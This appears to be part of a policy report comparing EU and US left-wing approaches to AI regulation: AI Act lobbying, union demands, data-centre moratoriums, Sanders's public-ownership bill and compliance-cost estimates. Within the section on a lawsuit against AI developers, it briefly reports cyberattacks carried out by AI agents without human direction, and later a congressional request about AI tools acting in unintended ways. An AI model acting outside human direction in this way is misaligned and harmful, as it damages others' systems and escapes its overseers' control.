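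After the vote in March 2024, Breton answered the charge that lobbyists had won by writing "Democracy one, Lobby zero". Brussels Signal also quotes him as saying that the EU was regulating "as little as possible – but as much as needed!", which is close to what Ponce Del Castillo had accused the Commission of. Still, "deregulatory" is a poor description of a law that created duties where there had mostly been voluntary guidelines. It better describes the law's effect on member states, which lost most of their freedom to add stricter rules.

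The 2026 amendment was a harder test for the Act's defenders. In November 2025 the S&D group warned the Commission that its draft amendment risked deregulation and a weaker digital rulebook, according to Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms*. In the June debate Greens/EFA and The Left said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act. But three-quarters of the Greens who took part in the vote then backed the amendment.

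Both groups may have had good reasons. They welcomed the amendment's ban on non-consensual sexual images, and MEPs had to accept or reject the whole package. *Plenary round-up* (Fergurson and Sochacka, 2026), a summary from Parliament's research service, maintains that the vote postponed parts of the Act without affecting its core.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, urged MEPs to reject the deal anyway. In *AI Omnibus deal*, it argued that if the EU rewrites safeguards whenever they become inconvenient, companies will keep pressing it to do so. The worry is reasonable, though rejecting the deal would have left the original August deadline in place.

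The defenders now focus more on enforcement. Greens/EFA's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) calls for an independent Digital Enforcement Agency instead of looser rules. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei, who became co-chair of Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models as a "first level of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice.

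Neither group's statements on these votes assess American AI law. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian who handled the amendment for the S&D in the civil liberties committee, wanted Europe to follow "its own model", combining competitiveness with fundamental rights, Fakti.bg reports. He did not say what was wrong with the American model. Diego Naranjo, an adviser at the campaign group Liberties, comes closer to doing so when he asks why, if European laws prevent innovation, they have not stopped the technology giants from consolidating their dominance. An American opponent of regulation could reply that compliance costs help the giants because they burden smaller rivals more.

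### A floor for labour law

Trade unions can seek stronger protections than the AI Act provides without asking for it to be amended. Article 2(11) lets the EU and its member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and it allows collective agreements that are more favourable too. This exception makes the Act's protections a minimum for workers, while for most other people, such as borrowers, they are also the maximum.

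The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents 45 million workers, wants the EU to go beyond that minimum. *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management* (October 2025), its letter to MEPs, asks for a separate directive on AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate workers. ETUC's member organisations supported the letter unanimously. ETUC's *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs* sets out much the same demands for the planned Quality Jobs Act.

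Suppose a warehouse buys high-risk software that ranks its staff by speed. Under the AI Act, the employer must tell the workers and their representatives before using it. ETUC wants unions to help decide whether to use it, with access to the relevant data and an explanation of how the software works. It also wants employers to be required to assess the health and safety risks first.

ETUC's second demand is "human in command". Under the AI Act, the person who oversees a high-risk system answers to the employer. ETUC wants workers to have the right to challenge and overturn the system's decisions, but it does not specify who would settle a challenge. This matters because a manager who reviews his own software's ranking offers much less protection than an outside arbitrator.

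ETUC's third demand is a ban on processing personal or psychological data unrelated to work. The Act already forbids most emotion recognition at work, but ETUC's ban would also stop an employer from, for example, using an employee's social media posts to predict whether she is about to resign.

ETUC also wants clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. It condemned the Commission's decision in February 2025 to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue. Without clear rules, it warned, the worker who operates a system might be blamed instead of the company that built or chose it. European unions therefore want the right to sue that Americans rely on, in addition to the duties in the AI Act.

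Moore and colleagues report that the European Transport Workers' Federation found the Act inadequate for its sector and wanted mandatory consultation before employers bring in AI. The public service federation wanted AI to support staff rather than replace them, and the food and tourism federation worried about surveillance on farms and in hotels. In Germany, the service union ver.di called for collective agreements on AI and for a right to contest automated decisions. But according to Moore and colleagues, unions had no significant part in making the Act. This may help explain why the Act's main workplace duty is only to inform people.

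In its letter, ETUC says it wants unions and employers to negotiate general rules on data, surveillance and the use of AI. They could then meet only about changes that break those rules. This could answer an objection employers might raise, that software changes too often to negotiate each update. If every update to a shift-planning program needed a meeting with the union, the company would either stop updating it or stop holding proper meetings.

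The plan also has a weakness that is harder to fix: it depends on unions, and many workers have none. By ETUC's own figures, the share of workers covered by collective bargaining fell from 72% in 2010 to 66% in 2018. A right to union involvement would do little for the uncovered third unless the directive also created rights that individuals could use. Some of ETUC's demands would do that, including the data ban and the right to challenge decisions. ETUC also wants governments to favour companies with collective agreements when awarding public contracts, which could raise coverage over time.

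ETUC does not judge American law in its demands. It criticises the market power of American technology companies, which it says concentrates wealth and undermines Europe's autonomy. But it also asks the EU to take the precautionary principle seriously, which is hard to reconcile with letting developers move first and filling gaps in the law later.

### The charge that the Act serves business

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog on lobbying, tried to measure how much access companies had while the EU negotiated the Act. Its researcher Bram Vranken reported the results in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (Social Europe, late 2023). In 2023, 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–2022. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 86%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day.

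In spring 2023 Parliament proposed that developers of what the Act now calls general-purpose models check their training data for bias, reduce risks to fundamental rights and lower their environmental impact. According to Vranken, the large American companies then turned to the Commission and national governments. European start-ups helped them. In France, Mistral AI hired Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, to run its relations with the EU, and he pushed the French government to oppose the rules.

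The German company Aleph Alpha lobbied its government. Vranken complains that the economy minister, Robert Habeck, ended up sounding like a spokesman for the technology industry. Habeck, a Green, was asking for "innovation-friendly" rules for these models while Green MEPs were fighting for strict ones.

The Left drew the harshest conclusion, describing the Act as a rush job that puts "profits over people". It invited Vranken onto its podcast with Cornelia Ernst, one of its German MEPs.

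Counting meetings shows who had access, but not who changed the law. Companies failed to keep these models largely unregulated, but the final Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks only for models with systemic risk, which is clearly weaker than what Parliament had proposed. Lobbying probably contributed, though the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect their few AI companies.

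Critics complained again about corporate lobbying when the Commission proposed amending the Act. An analysis by campaigners, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, matched the proposed changes to requests from Google, Microsoft and Meta. It also found that Meta had started to pay more attention to far-right MEPs, only one of whom it had met in the previous term. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*, Leïla Chaibi, a French MEP from The Left, planned to ask the Commission about the influence of American technology lobbies, and about thirty MEPs from the three left groups were to co-sign her question.

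The open letter that 150 European companies signed against the Act in 2023 is some evidence that it doesn't serve business. Critics can answer that companies often resist new duties even when they benefit from the law as a whole, for instance from a single set of rules for 27 countries. But if support and opposition from business both count as evidence of capture, it is unclear what would count against it. The comparison between Parliament's proposals and the final text is better evidence of whether business captured the Act.

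### A law without a right to refuse

Moore and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats AI as inevitable because it regulates how employers bring AI into the workplace but gives workers no way to refuse it.

They find this assumption in the Act's stated purposes, which include promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI, and in an earlier Commission paper's reference to promoting its "development and deployment". They also point out that ChatGPT disrupted the legislative process when strikes and economic trouble did not. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because ChatGPT changed what legislators were trying to regulate. Legislators would have had to rewrite the draft even if ChatGPT's maker had no political influence.

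Their argument about consent is stronger. A worker who learns that software will monitor her still has to accept the monitoring or risk her job. They write that being told about it does not make workers feel less watched. They want workers to have a right to refuse, and ask why unions have hardly discussed opting out of AI or abolishing it.

The Act does ban some workplace uses of AI, such as most emotion recognition. It does not give workers a right to refuse algorithmic monitoring, but Article 2(11) allows member states to create one and unions to negotiate one. The critics of inevitability and the unions could therefore work for the same national laws.

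Bailey and Mansouri (2025), two academics at the University of Birmingham, expect less from legislation. They fear that the EU will weaken or repeal the Act in response to demands from the Trump administration or to global competition, and report that it paused its investigations into Elon Musk's platform X under pressure from trade talks. They would rather see people organise. Their examples include Hollywood screenwriters, whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI to write scripts, activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, and a community group in Chile that campaigned against a data centre that would have used large amounts of water.

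These examples are also encouraging for the unions, because the screenwriters won their limits through collective bargaining, without an AI Act. But the writers had a strong union and employers who could not easily replace them, while a job applicant rejected by software has no coworkers to strike with.

*AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, makes a broader version of the critique. It argues that European and American AI policy are both based on the neoliberal belief that markets mostly regulate themselves and that people are rational individuals who can protect their own interests. European privacy law, for instance, often relies on consent, although hardly anyone can understand what a company will do with their data. One person's consent can also affect others, because companies use the combined data to profile whole groups.

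They make the same complaint about the AI Act, which in their view has no way to assess harm to groups or to society. This is only partly right, because the Act requires checks for bias, which involve comparing groups, and its rules on systemic risk concern large-scale harm. However, it leaves most of that work to the companies themselves and gives communities no say in whether anyone should build a system.

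They also dismiss fines as a minor cost for large firms. That may be true of how regulators have used fines so far, but the AI Act's maximum fines rise with turnover, so even a very large company would notice them. The alternatives they list include suspending harmful systems and barring offenders from public contracts. The EU can already order a dangerous system or model off the market, but the AI Act does not bar companies from public contracts.

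None of these writers prefers the American approach. Moore and colleagues mention American policy only briefly, to note the president's call for a moratorium on AI regulation. They concede that the AI Act is probably the world's strongest law so far relevant to workers' rights, and they warn that pausing it would increase the risks to workers. Ericson and colleagues object to both systems but side with the EU on timing. They criticise laws that act only after harm has occurred, because by then the technology is widespread and harder to control.

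### Public computing and digital sovereignty

Ericson and colleagues think that even well-designed rules may fail as long as private companies own the computers, data and models that everyone else depends on. They want governments to pay for computing clusters open to campaign groups and cooperatives as well as universities. They also propose public AI labs, independent of government in the way public broadcasters are, and data collections that communities control. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that preserves recordings of the Māori language and keeps control of the data.

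Other parts of the left argue for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. ETUC wants the EU to support open-source AI for this reason, along with antitrust enforcement and fair taxation. In November 2025 the Greens opposed the amendment on these grounds, accusing the Commission of putting deregulation ahead of Europe's autonomy (MLex, *EU digital law revisions risk eroding tech sovereignty, Green lawmakers say*, 2025). The argument also has support outside the left's parties and campaign groups. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, warns that looser rules may entrench foreign companies in markets they already dominate.

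But opponents of strict rules can appeal to sovereignty too. The 150 companies that wrote against the AI Act claimed it would endanger Europe's "technological sovereignty", and Mistral lobbied against strict rules much as its American competitors did. A European owner may pay taxes in Europe and answer to European courts, but it still has to make a profit. Anyone on the left who wants European AI therefore has to decide whether European ownership is enough or whether the public should own it.

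Ericson and colleagues warn that when public money goes into partnerships between governments and companies, the public often carries the risk while the company keeps the profit. They want governments to make investment decisions openly, under democratic oversight, and to judge them by their long-term social effects.

Bailey and Mansouri doubt that Europe should build so much computing capacity. The EU plans to triple its data processing capacity within five to seven years, which they expect to be disastrous for the environment whatever happens to the AI Act. Ericson and colleagues partly answer this concern by favouring small AI systems built for local problems, which use far fewer resources than the largest models. But such systems would do little to replace the American models that European companies and public authorities already use. A public lab that tried to compete with those models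 would need data centres of a similar size, and people living nearby would have the same reasons to object.

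## The left in the United States: federal rules, state powers, or a halt to building

Americans who object to a data centre near their homes have allies in Congress. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had stopped new data centres and 12 states were considering doing the same, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats, wants to halt construction nationwide.

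Unlike the European left, which is debating an existing law, the American left has no federal AI law to defend, so it is debating what to demand first. Some Democrats want federal rules that leave stronger state laws in place. Unions want workers to have a say over AI, but they disagree about data centers. Others want to stop the industry from growing or want the public to own part of it, and Bernie Sanders wants both.

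### A federal minimum

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set minimum rules for AI and let the states go further. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argues for this approach and proposes federal bans on the most dangerous uses, safeguards for other risky uses and a general privacy law. She argues that nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI, so Congress should let states try different methods and learn from the results. Utah, for instance, lets companies test products under relaxed rules while officials monitor them, and California has imposed duties on developers.

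Alvarez concedes that small companies may be right to complain about the cost of following many state laws. But she blames the patchwork on the large companies, which opposed federal privacy bills that would have replaced many of those laws. Her charge of inconsistency is fair, but start-ups that did not oppose the bills still face the same costs. She also expects Congress to step in if state laws ever truly conflict, as it did in the 1990s when courts disagreed about whether websites were liable for their users' posts. Congress settled that conflict largely in the websites' favour, which makes the example awkward for critics of the industry.

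Her model is the Clean Air Act, which is more complicated than a federal minimum. States may generally set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power stations. For new cars, only California may set its own limits, with a federal waiver, and other states may copy them. Carmakers therefore face two sets of limits instead of fifty, which removes much of the objection to a patchwork of state laws. But the federal government can take the waiver away, and Alvarez notes that California's recent policies no longer have one. A similar system for AI would make California's law on frontier models depend on who is president.

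Representative Lori Trahan also wants strict federal rules, but she was willing to trade some state powers for them. When she released the Great American AI Act in June 2026, the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day, saying the act did "not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said that Congress had to build a consensus first.

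Trahan could reply that an uncompromising bill with no Republican votes would protect nobody while Trump can veto it. Her critics could answer that the states would lose their powers at once, while the effect of the federal duties would depend on how well the administration enforced them.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The agency would bring the US closer to the EU's cross-sector approach, and it could update its rules without a new statute each time. But keeping it independent would be difficult. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the commission's statute let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect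 or misconduct.

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left of the House Democrats. He began with a smaller demand, calling in the week of the election for AI executives to testify under oath.

### Worker power first

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions with nearly 15 million workers, wants employers to negotiate over AI before they introduce it. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight priorities. Employers would need workers' consent to collect data about them. A person would review automated decisions on pay, schedules, discipline, hiring and firing, and workers could appeal. Workers could also overrule software without being punished, so a nurse who thought a program had wrongly rated a patient as low-risk could act on her own judgement.

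Among its other priorities, the federation wants developers to get consent from artists and pay them before training models on their work. It wants unions to take part in taxpayer-funded AI research, and public agencies to consult their staff before buying AI tools. It wants the law to hold AI companies liable for harm to workers, with large financial penalties.

European unions want much of the same, but they are asking for additions to the AI Act, while the AFL-CIO is starting with much less. It has turned to the states for help. Its state federations formed an AI task force in 2025, led by the heads of the Massachusetts and California federations. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO is pressing legislatures to restrict worker surveillance and to stop AI from making healthcare decisions without human oversight.

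The left has found it hard to win state laws, even where Democrats govern. In 2025 unions backed a California bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline someone. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, warned that people would otherwise lose their jobs "without sufficient cause", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

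Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a group close to the technology industry, told the newspaper that the AFL-CIO's campaign would slow wage and economic growth. He argued that societies often get richer by replacing workers, as they did with lift operators, and that unions should ask for better help for people who lose their jobs. The AFL-CIO already asks for that help, including retraining and income support, but it disagrees with Atkinson about whether workers should also have a say before their jobs disappear. A lift operator who never found similar work could accept his argument about the economy as a whole and still want to negotiate.

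A programme based on bargaining would reach a smaller share of workers in the US, where union contracts cover only about one worker in nine, than in the EU, where they cover about two in three. American workers without a union contract would benefit from the rights to appeal and to human review only if legislators wrote them into law. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO's technology institute and other groups asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, better known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, later signed the request too.

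### Data centres divide the unions

Electricians and office workers have opposite interests in a new data centre. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centres, fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. The next month, data centres accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centre work.

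The building unions have made deals with the companies that provide this work. In March their national federation announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. Electricians and plumbers have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres, according to Bomey.

The dispute became public in August. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of the Virginia electricians' local, wrote in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep using streaming services, online banking and chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of a union for office workers, replied in the *Guardian* that unions should jointly oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman's argument works better for banking than for AI, since Americans banked online long before the current boom. But Turner is asking electricians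 to give up jobs they have now to protect office jobs that may disappear.

Some unions outside construction also work with the industry. The American Federation of Teachers partners with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared with Sanders when he presented his moratorium bill, but later said the union does not support a national moratorium.

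The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, make the narrower demand that every robotaxi and self-driving truck carry a human "safety operator". Companies reply that human drivers cause so many deaths that they should be replaced once machines are safer. If machines do prove safer, that will weaken the union's argument about safety but not its argument about jobs.

Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, but the AFL-CIO's leaders have not taken up their cause. Mills Rodrigo thinks the labour movement cannot benefit from this opposition unless it settles its differences or overrules some of its most powerful unions. But the AFL-CIO may be right to wait, because if it backed a moratorium, it could lose the building unions' support for the workplace rules its members mostly agree on.

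### Stopping construction

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their moratorium in March 2026. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover other sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have the densely packed or liquid-cooled equipment typical of AI. Companies could keep running existing data centres but not upgrade them, and work on unfinished ones would stop.

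The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government must approve AI products before release.
- Workers must share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centres must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They must have the local community's consent, take no subsidies and create union jobs.

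The bill's main effect would be to stop companies from building until Congress acts, whereas now they can build while it argues. Supporters see this as the only way to make the industry want a law. An opponent could object that the halt would never end, because no statute can guarantee conditions as broad as these. A later Congress could still legally repeal the moratorium whether or not anyone had met the conditions, but a minority in the Senate could block the repeal.

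Supporters want a halt for different reasons. Sanders does not want a few billionaires to decide how AI reshapes the economy and democracy. Ocasio-Cortez points to surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. A halt to construction could slow the rise in electricity demand and would probably delay more powerful models, but people could go on making deepfakes with existing models.

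Cy McNeill, an industry lobbyist with the Data Center Coalition, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Companies might also build abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of American computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. The ban would not stop China, which makes its own, less advanced AI chips.

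Some objections come from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why Democrats are panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspect that AI companies may welcome a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, not because they fear their products. Companies could have both motives, and a financial motive does not show that the danger is imaginary.

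Support for a moratorium has grown, but from a low base. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, called for a national moratorium the same day (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). A week later, the idea still had few supporters in Congress (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

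In the November elections, voters in several places backed local measures against data centres. Two weeks later, senior House Democrats and two newly elected members held a press conference to demand the national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One of them, Chellie Pingree of Maine, is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department.

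### Suing to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, and three newer nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. Congress had not stopped the companies from developing or releasing new AI models. The groups want a judge to do so, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

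The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including their computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites cyberattacks that AI agents carried out without human direction and uses the companies' own statements as evidence against them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

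The nonprofits must first show they have the right to sue, because the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This may be enough, since in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

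Proving that the companies broke the law will be harder. A developer's warning that its product may one day be catastrophic does not make the product unlawful. The cyberattacks are better evidence, since they have already affected other people's systems. But a judge who accepted that evidence might order the companies only to secure their testing, which is far less than the nonprofits want. Even if the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the ruling would bind only five companies, leaving out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

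The nonprofits are following the American method by relying on a statute that never mentions AI, as supporters of existing law would want. But they want the court to act before the worst harm occurs, which is the purpose of the European approach. If they lose, they will have a stronger argument that existing law is not enough.

### Public ownership

In June 2026 Sanders announced a bill for a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. According to Roll Call, the government would have voting shares and as many board seats as private shareholders, so it could block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the public's board members, subject to Senate confirmation. Profits could pay for healthcare and education, or go directly to citizens. Sanders argues that the public has earned its share because companies trained their models on what people wrote and made.

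Sanders compares the fund to those of Norway and Alaska, but neither is a close precedent. Alaska's fund invests money from oil and minerals, pays residents about $1,000 a year, and has no seats on oil companies' boards. Norway's fund usually buys small stakes in foreign companies. The two funds show that a government can share out the wealth from an industry, but not that it can steer the industry through board seats.

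A government that owned half of OpenAI would also profit from OpenAI's growth, which might make it a more lenient regulator. The value of the fund would depend partly on the data centres that Sanders wants to stop. Supporters could answer that governments already tax companies they regulate, and that a public director can see documents a regulator has to demand. The more practical worry is that in 2026 Sanders's plan would have let Trump nominate half the members of AI companies' boards. Trump has said he likes the idea of making the public "a partner" in these companies.

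Other socialists want to go further. The Democratic Socialists of America call for collective ownership of major industries, including energy and transport. Public control of the electricity that data centres need would give voters some power over AI even if its developers stayed private. Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that competition for profit pushes companies to take risks that should worry people concerned with present harms as much as those who fear extinction.

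The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, focuses on breaking it up. Its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* argues that a few companies dominate AI because they control the data and computing power. It calls for requiring companies to show that their products do no harm, and it warns that a policy centred on audits could strengthen the industry. That warning applies directly to Trahan's plans, which rely on outside experts to evaluate models. Evaluators who depend on the largest developers for access and income might hesitate to fail their models. Her June draft would have partly addressed this problem by having a federal body license the auditors.

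### The law they rarely mention

American left-wing proposals seldom use the AI Act as either a model or a warning. Alvarez's case for a federal minimum, the AFL-CIO's principles and the moratorium bill do not mention it. Alvarez's mix of bans and safeguards resembles the AI Act's, but her examples are American, such as New Hampshire's and Oregon's limits on live biometric identification by police.

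The AI Now Institute is an exception. In April 2023, it and more than 50 experts published a brief urging the EU to cover general-purpose models in the AI Act and to prevent developers from using a legal disclaimer to avoid responsibility.

American examples are probably more persuasive in Congress, where opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning. The moratorium bill's sponsors may have overlooked its effect on Europe. Its export ban would apply to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands, which include government approval of AI products before release. The AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models and gives communities no veto over data centres. Unless the Commerce Secretary interpreted "comparable" generously, the bill would cut the EU off from American AI chips.

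### What Democrats can do from January

The Democrats' first AI bills in the new Congress will probably be more modest than a moratorium. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has said that protecting consumers from higher electricity costs is a priority. Trahan plans one bill to have independent experts test leading models against safety standards, and another to clarify when companies are liable for what their AI systems do. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.

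Senate Democrats have not settled how to organise their work on AI legislation. One senator has proposed a special committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). This could keep bills from stalling between existing committees, but the chairs of those committees may not want to give up their authority over AI bills.

Whatever they choose, they will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so with 54 seats the Democrats would need six Republican senators to send a bill to Trump. Claims Journal reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives.

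Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending. Trump could veto that too, but doing so would hurt him more politically. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left websites' legal protections in place, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks AI legislation is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

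Congress can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security and to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. The companies could have ignored that letter, but from January the same Democrats can chair committees with subpoena power.

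## Do the rules hold developers back?

American opponents of AI regulation often point out that Europe has the AI Act and almost none of the leading AI companies. They conclude that Europe is losing its AI industry because of the law. The Act's defenders blame older problems. European start-ups have more trouble raising money, pay more for electricity, lose researchers to better-paid jobs in America, and sell into a market still divided by national rules. Both sides could be right, since a law can make an old weakness worse, but loosening the Act would do little for a start-up that cannot raise money.

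### The size and age of the gap

Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, counts the notable AI models each country produces. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, give figures for venture capital in all industries. The table's figures on AI venture capital come from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and its computing figures come from a 2025 dataset by the research group Epoch AI.

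| Measure | US | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 2 |
| Venture capital for AI, 2023 | $68 billion | $8 billion (EU) |
| Share of AI supercomputing power in Epoch AI's dataset, 2025 | About 75% | About 5% (EU) |
| Venture capital in all industries, yearly average over a decade | 0.7% of GDP | 0.2% of GDP (EU) |
| Venture capital funds above $1 billion, since 2013 | 137 | 11 (EU) |

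One of the two European models was British, so the EU apparently produced one. The count leaves out most of the industry, because its compilers pick models by hand for technical advances, citations or historical importance. A French company that builds a good medical product on an American model adds nothing to France's total. The computing figures are also rough, since Epoch AI's dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

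The newest investment figures are even more lopsided. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). China came second with $12.4 billion, so no single EU country attracted more than that.

Much of this gap is older than the AI Act. The European Court of Auditors found that American venture investment in AI exceeded the EU's by more than €10 billion in 2020, and that the difference had more than doubled in two years. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Europe's shortage of large funds also affects industries that the Act barely regulates.

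The investment gap is older than the Act, but it has grown a great deal since 2021, so the Act may have contributed to it. American investment is concentrated in California, however, which attracted $218 billion of the 2025 total even though it regulates technology more heavily than most states and has had a broad privacy law since 2020. Investors put up with its rules because the researchers, the customers and the other investors are there. A region with less to offer may lose investment if it regulates as heavily.

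Energy and talent matter too. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a serious handicap for anyone training large models. The US has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Europe could benefit if more researchers and developers stayed in Europe, provided its companies found the money to hire them.

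The AI Act may even help with the fragmented market, since it takes the place of up to 27 national laws. *Empires of Exceptionalism* (Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez, 2024), a paper from the free-market think tank ECIPE, accuses the EU of using regulation to slow AI down so that Europe can catch up. But it also accepts that the EU's internal market might have fragmented if the EU had waited.

### What compliance costs

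The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs date from 2021 and are based on the Commission's first draft, written before negotiators added rules for general-purpose models.

A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated the cost of compliance for a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The work on data, documentation, information for customers, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking its own work. A company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

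The Commission's own estimate was much lower. It expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the duties for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The estimates differ mainly because the Commission assumed developers would do much of the work anyway.

Opponents of the draft used the same study to reach a far higher figure. The Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. The €400,000 roughly equals CEPS's highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance, and the 40% follows if the company normally earns a 10% profit on its turnover.

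The CEPS researchers objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to developers who weren't already doing any of the required work. The two sides disagree less about the cost of each task than about what companies would do without the law. Outsiders can't easily settle that question because few companies publish how carefully they test their products.

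The study's figures do show why size matters. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of €2 million sells one credit-scoring program and has no quality management system. In its first year it would pay

€29,000 + €193,000 = €222,000

at the low end and €359,000 at the high end, which is 11% to 18% of its turnover. A large provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 100 high-risk systems and a quality management system already in place would pay

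100 × €29,000 = €2.9 million

or about 0.015% of its turnover. The start-up's burden is more than 700 times as heavy in relation to its size.

This is close to the worst case. A start-up that makes medical software already has a quality management system, and banks may demand most of the documentation from their suppliers anyway. The Act also lets the smallest companies use a simpler quality management system. Once a company has paid to set one up, compliance for a second product costs much less than for the first. Even so, the fixed cost falls at the stage when a company is least able to pay it.

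The law has required hardly any company to pay this cost yet, since the duties for credit scoring and hiring start only in December 2027. So far, these duties could have widened the gap only if companies and investors reacted to them in advance.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

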